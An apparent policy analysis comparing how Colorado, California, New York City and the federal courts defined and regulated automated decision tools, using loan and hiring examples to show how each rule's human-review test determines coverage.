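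The Colorado Department of Law filed its proposal on 11 August. In its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the department offered two definitions of "materially influence" and asked the public to choose between them. The statute excludes any output that is only a "de minimis" (negligible) factor, so the dispute was over how small a factor has to be to count as negligible.

Suppose a bank's software scores a loan applicant at 40 out of 100. A loan officer reads the score, checks the applicant's income and debts, and refuses the loan mostly because of the debts.

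Under the trivial-factor definition, a factor is negligible only if its effect on the outcome is "trifling, trivial, or incidental". If a bank officer considered both a score and the applicant's debts, the score would probably count, even if the debts mattered more. The bank could avoid this result by showing, for example, that the officer had written down a decision before seeing the score.

Under the substantial-factor definition, a factor may be negligible if other information played a "significantly larger role". The bank would have a good chance of showing that the score was negligible, because it could point to the officer's separate review of the debts, knowledge of lending and authority to decide either way.

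The substantial-factor definition reused a phrase from the 2024 law but narrowed its meaning. Under that law, a substantial factor was one that assisted a decision and was capable of altering it. The loan score would easily have met that test.

Offering alternatives is what the D.C. Circuit recommended to OSHA in the workplace lead case, and it worked here. Either definition could become final without surprising anyone. But the two versions shared a passage, word for word. In both, the department would presume that an output materially influenced a decision if three things were true:

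1. the output was about the person concerned;
2. the decision-maker reviewed it, or someone used it to screen the information the decision-maker saw;
3. the decision was consistent with it.

The company could rebut the presumption with evidence, and the two versions differed on what evidence would do.

### What the October draft settled

The department wanted comments by 4 September so it could revise the draft before the hearing. SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, asked for a stronger substantial-factor definition and wanted the department to recognize that software that merely sorts cases for human review does not materially influence a decision. AFSA's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Rules* (2026), from an association of consumer lenders, credited the August draft with responding to July's informal comments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce complained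 that Colorado's definitions were still broader than California's.

The department had promised a revised draft by 23 September but released it on 6 October, 20 days before the hearing. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) gives the Chamber's account of the changes. By that account, the department had adopted the substantial-factor definition and kept one defense that appeared only in the rejected August version. The defense covers decisions that follow a fixed and consistently applied cut-off, such as a minimum grade average.

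The Chamber welcomed this but still disputed much of the draft:

- **The presumption.** A trained reviewer who independently reaches the same answer as the software would trigger it. Crenshaw argued that this "conflates correlation with causation" and penalizes accurate tools.
- **Sources of data.** Companies would have to name the specific brokers, courts, schools or employers that supplied personal data. The Chamber wanted them to name only categories of source.
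- **Scores.** A person could demand the actual score or prediction about them. The Chamber feared that people could use disclosed scores to work out how a model operates.
- **Timing.** The rules would take effect on 1 January 2027. The department offered to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations", but the Chamber wanted at least 12 months, or a binding promise in the rule itself.

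Crenshaw is right that agreement between a person and a machine does not prove that the machine influenced the person. But the presumption only determines who has to produce evidence, and the company is much better placed than a rejected applicant to show how it made its decision.

EPIC's counsel, Kara Williams, testified at the hearing on 26 October that many of the draft rules would let companies that use these systems "continue to avoid responsibility" for harm. According to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*, business groups at the same hearing asked for more time to comply and warned of conflicts with existing laws.

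The attorney general adopted final rules on 19 November, 100 days after filing the proposal. Staney (2026) reports in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* that the adopted text keeps a presumption for scores and recommendations that an employer reviews. To rebut it, an employer needs evidence of what else the recruiter looked at, how much time they had and whether they could disagree with the score.

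Comments therefore settled the question on which the department had offered a choice, and the presumption in both versions survived. This is consistent with cognitive lock-in, but a simpler explanation is that the statute expressly allows the department to clarify material influence through "presumptions, illustrative examples, and objective indicators", which gave it good legal grounds to keep the presumption.

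### What the department could not reach

Some of the loopholes EPIC identified are in the statute, so no rule could close them. The statute excludes tools that people use only to summarize, organize, translate, draft or route information for human review. An employer might use a language model to condense each job application to a paragraph, and the model might regularly leave out career breaks for some applicants and mention them for others. If researchers found that such summaries change who gets hired, the department could not delete the exclusion, though it could perhaps argue that a slanted summary does more than summarize.

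The department had more freedom to decide who is responsible. The August draft, Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), introduced the term "midstream developer" for a company that builds someone else's covered system into its own product. Such a company would have to collect the original developer's documentation and pass it on. In the notice, the department also asked who should answer to applicants when a staffing agency runs the software and an employer relies on the result, a situation the statute does not mention.

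The same rulemaking covered a second 2026 law, on chatbots. The legislature specified the harms that operators must address but let the attorney general add to the metrics they report. Operators must have procedures for users at risk of suicide or self-harm, and must protect minors from sexual content and simulated emotional dependence. They must also report each year on how well their safeguards work. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* explains that the law did not require rules, but that the office thought companies needed to know what to report. If a better way to detect suicidal users appears, the office can update the reporting requirements without new legislation.

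Neither law could address the break-ins of 2026, even though OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face three weeks before Colorado filed its proposal. The decision-making law concerns decisions about individuals, and the August draft interpreted the chatbot law's phrase "accessible to the general public" to exclude systems that a company makes available only to its own staff.

### California's shrinking definition

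California's privacy agency began with much more freedom. In November 2020, voters approved a privacy law that required the agency to write rules on people's rights to get information about automated decision-making and to opt out of it, but the law did not define the technology. In September 2021, the agency asked the public, among other things, which activities should count as automated decision-making.

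It published its first draft definition in November 2023 and narrowed it twice:

| Text | Technology that processes personal information counts if it is used to |
|---|---|
| Draft of November 2023 | Make or carry out a decision, or facilitate a human decision |
| Draft of March 2024, kept in the formal proposal of November 2024 | Carry out a decision, replace a human decision, or substantially facilitate one as a key factor |
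| Revision of May 2025, kept in the final rules | Replace or substantially replace human decision-making |

Under the 2023 draft, the loan score of 40 would have counted because it helped the officer decide. Under the 2024 text, it would have counted only if it was a key factor. The final definition probably excludes it. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that technology substantially replaces a human decision when a business uses the output without human involvement. A person is involved only if they:

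- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyze it together with any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision.

The agency narrowed the definition mainly because of cost and politics. Businesses argued that the earlier wording would cover ordinary software, including spreadsheets, and that broad AI policy belonged to the legislature. The agency estimated that the whole package, which also covered cybersecurity audits and risk assessments, would cost about $3.5 billion in the first year. Board member Alastair Mactaggart shared the concern about overreach, and in April 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom wrote to the agency to urge restraint. The May revision, which came within weeks of his letter, also dropped the rules on profiling people for targeted advertising.

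None of these reasons was based on new evidence that automated advice was less harmful than the agency had thought. Language models became much better at giving such advice between 2023 and 2025, which was, if anything, a reason to keep the broader definition.

The agency could make this change quickly because it treated the May text as sufficiently related to its proposal, so it took comments for a little over three weeks instead of another 45 days. Widening the definition by a similar amount would have been riskier, as it is with federal rules, and the one-year limit would have left the agency little time for a new notice.

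The board adopted the rules in July 2025, and businesses must comply with the part on automated decisions from 1 January 2027, the same day Colorado's rules take effect. Zweifel-Keegan calls the original law's treatment of automated decisions "essentially a placeholder", so the agency chose most of this framing itself. It also abandoned its first version without a court order.

California's version has also spread. Colorado's substantial-factor definition covers a reviewer's understanding, independent analysis and authority, much like California's test for human involvement. The trade groups that cited California did not get its definition, because human review in Colorado is only evidence against a presumption. But Colorado used another government's test as a convenient model before anyone knew how well it worked, as two states did when they copied the federal computing threshold.

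### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires an employer that uses an automated employment decision tool to have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, to publish a summary of the results and to tell candidates about the tool. The law was the first of its kind in the country, according to the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026).

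The city's rules require the auditor to calculate how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, then divide each group's rate by the highest rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law does not set a minimum ratio or require the audit to cover age or disability.

The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had to decide what that meant. Under its rules, a tool is covered only if the employer:

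1. relies on its output alone;
2. gives the output more weight than any other criterion; or
3. uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person.

An employer needs an audit if it gives the software's score 40% of the weight and an interview and references 30% each. It would not need one if it gave the score 30% and the other two 35% each, even though the software and its possible bias would be the same.

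The department proposed its rules in September 2022, published a second version that December and, after a hearing on each proposal, adopted final rules in April 2023. The revisions made small changes to the definition. The September text also covered employers that used an output to "modify" a human conclusion, but the December text dropped that word. The final rules removed a technical condition about how developers refine a model, which slightly widened the range of software that could qualify. All three versions required that the score outweigh every other criterion.

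The wording of the council's statute allowed a range of meanings. In ordinary English, a score that accounts for a third of a hiring decision could well "substantially assist" it. The department chose a narrow meaning in its first proposal and kept it.

Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this definition, which makes the law hard to enforce. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues examined 391 employers and found that 18 had published an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. An outsider usually cannot tell whether the others broke the law, because some may not use such tools and others may have concluded that their tools did not carry enough weight to be covered.

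The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025. The department had received only two complaints in two years. It reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Better enforcement could fix part of this under the existing rule, but it would not help an applicant whose employer gives a biased score slightly less weight than an interview.

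The city has had evidence of these problems since 2024 and could amend the weighting test through another comment period and hearing, but it hasn't. Practical lock-in could be the reason, but low demand is an equally good explanation, since job applicants who don't know that software scored them have no reason to complain.

### Machine evidence in the federal courts

The federal courts write their own rules of procedure and evidence under a 1934 statute. An advisory committee of judges, lawyers and scholars drafts a rule, and a second committee decides whether to publish it for public comment. After the comment period, the draft goes back through both committees, then to the Judicial Conference (the courts' policymaking body) and the Supreme Court. The rule takes effect unless Congress intervenes. The process usually takes about three years.

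The committee on evidence noticed that a party could avoid a check on reliability by offering a program's output without an expert. Evidence Rule 702 requires a judge to check that an expert's testimony rests on reliable methods. Suppose a company in a copyright case has an AI system compare two songs and report that they are 92% similar. The judge would ask a musicologist how they reached that figure, but a lawyer who submitted only the printout might avoid the question.

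Proposed Rule 707, which the judiciary published in August 2025, would apply the Rule 702 requirements to "machine-generated evidence". The text does not use the term AI, which avoids having to decide which programs are intelligent. But the phrase also covers the output of a bathroom scale, so the committee exempted "simple scientific instruments". An earlier draft had also exempted routinely used commercial software. Each exemption again made it difficult to decide what the rule should cover. A phone's mapping app, for example, is routine commercial software that also uses machine learning.

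The Justice Department opposed the proposal before publication, partly because it thought Rule 702 was already adequate. Other critics worried that the rule might appear to approve of offering machine output without an expert, and so encourage lawyers to do it.

Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that the judiciary's work on AI is held up by concerns about burdens on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and "how to even define AI". Officials are "inching toward mothballing the prominent project", despite vivid examples of the technology's risks.

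If the committee does shelve the draft, no early framing will have been locked in. The committee can drop a published draft without having to defend the decision in court, and judges can keep applying the existing rules, which predate modern AI but are general enough to cover each new kind of output. The committee had also drafted a separate rule on deepfakes and held it in reserve in case courts began to have serious trouble with them. Holding a rule in reserve takes little effort and prepares for a risk without committing to a definition early, but it also makes it easy to put off a decision.

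The departments in Colorado and New York City each had a legislature's definition to interpret. California's agency had no such definition, but voters had told it to write rules. The evidence committee had neither a definition nor an instruction to act, which probably made the project more likely to stall.

### One recruiter under three rules

An example shows how the three finished rules differ in practice. An employer's software gives a job applicant a score of 45 out of 100. A trained recruiter reads the score and the application, interviews the applicant and rejects them. The employer gives the score and the interview equal weight, and the recruiter is free to ignore the score.

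| Rule | Does it cover the software? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | No | The score does not outweigh the interview |
| California | Probably not | A qualified person reviewed other information and had authority to decide |
| Colorado | Probably | The recruiter saw the score, and the employer would have to show that it was negligible |

Colorado's August draft used a nearly identical example, in which a score was weighted equally with interviewers' scores, to illustrate what an employer must tell a rejected candidate. The employer might still rebut the presumption, but it would have difficulty arguing that half of the decision was negligible.

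In all three places, the rule depends on how much a person relied on the machine. That made sense when the main worry was a computer rejecting people without anyone checking. It is less useful if reviewers usually go along with a score, even when they have the training and authority to overrule it. The recruiter above might have judged the interview more harshly after seeing the score of 45. California's test would still treat the recruiter's involvement as genuine, because it considers what reviewers know, read and may decide, not how often they disagree with the software. Colorado's presumption suits the problem better because it requires an employer to produce evidence that the review was independent.

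Staged drafts let officials move this line. California moved it a long way, Colorado chose between two positions, and New York City adjusted it slightly. Most of the changes reduced the number of systems covered. The pressure came largely from businesses that would have to comply, so the drafts were not equally open to everyone.

The Colorado and New York City statutes set firmer limits than California's. They specified that the rules would cover decisions about individuals and that coverage would depend on a tool's influence on a human decision. California's statute fixed only the subject, and the agency arrived at a similar test on its own, so statutory wording can't fully explain why all three rules depend on human involvement. Cost also matters, because a rule that exempts decisions reviewed by a person lets many companies avoid its duties by keeping someone in the process.

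If evidence accumulates that this kind of review rarely changes anything, each government would have to fix its rules differently. California's agency could return to its 2024 definition, but it would need a full new notice and a new cost estimate. New York City's department could replace its weighting test under the existing law. Colorado's attorney general could adopt the trivial-factor definition by amending the rule, and people have already commented on its text. Covering tools that only summarize an application would require legislation.
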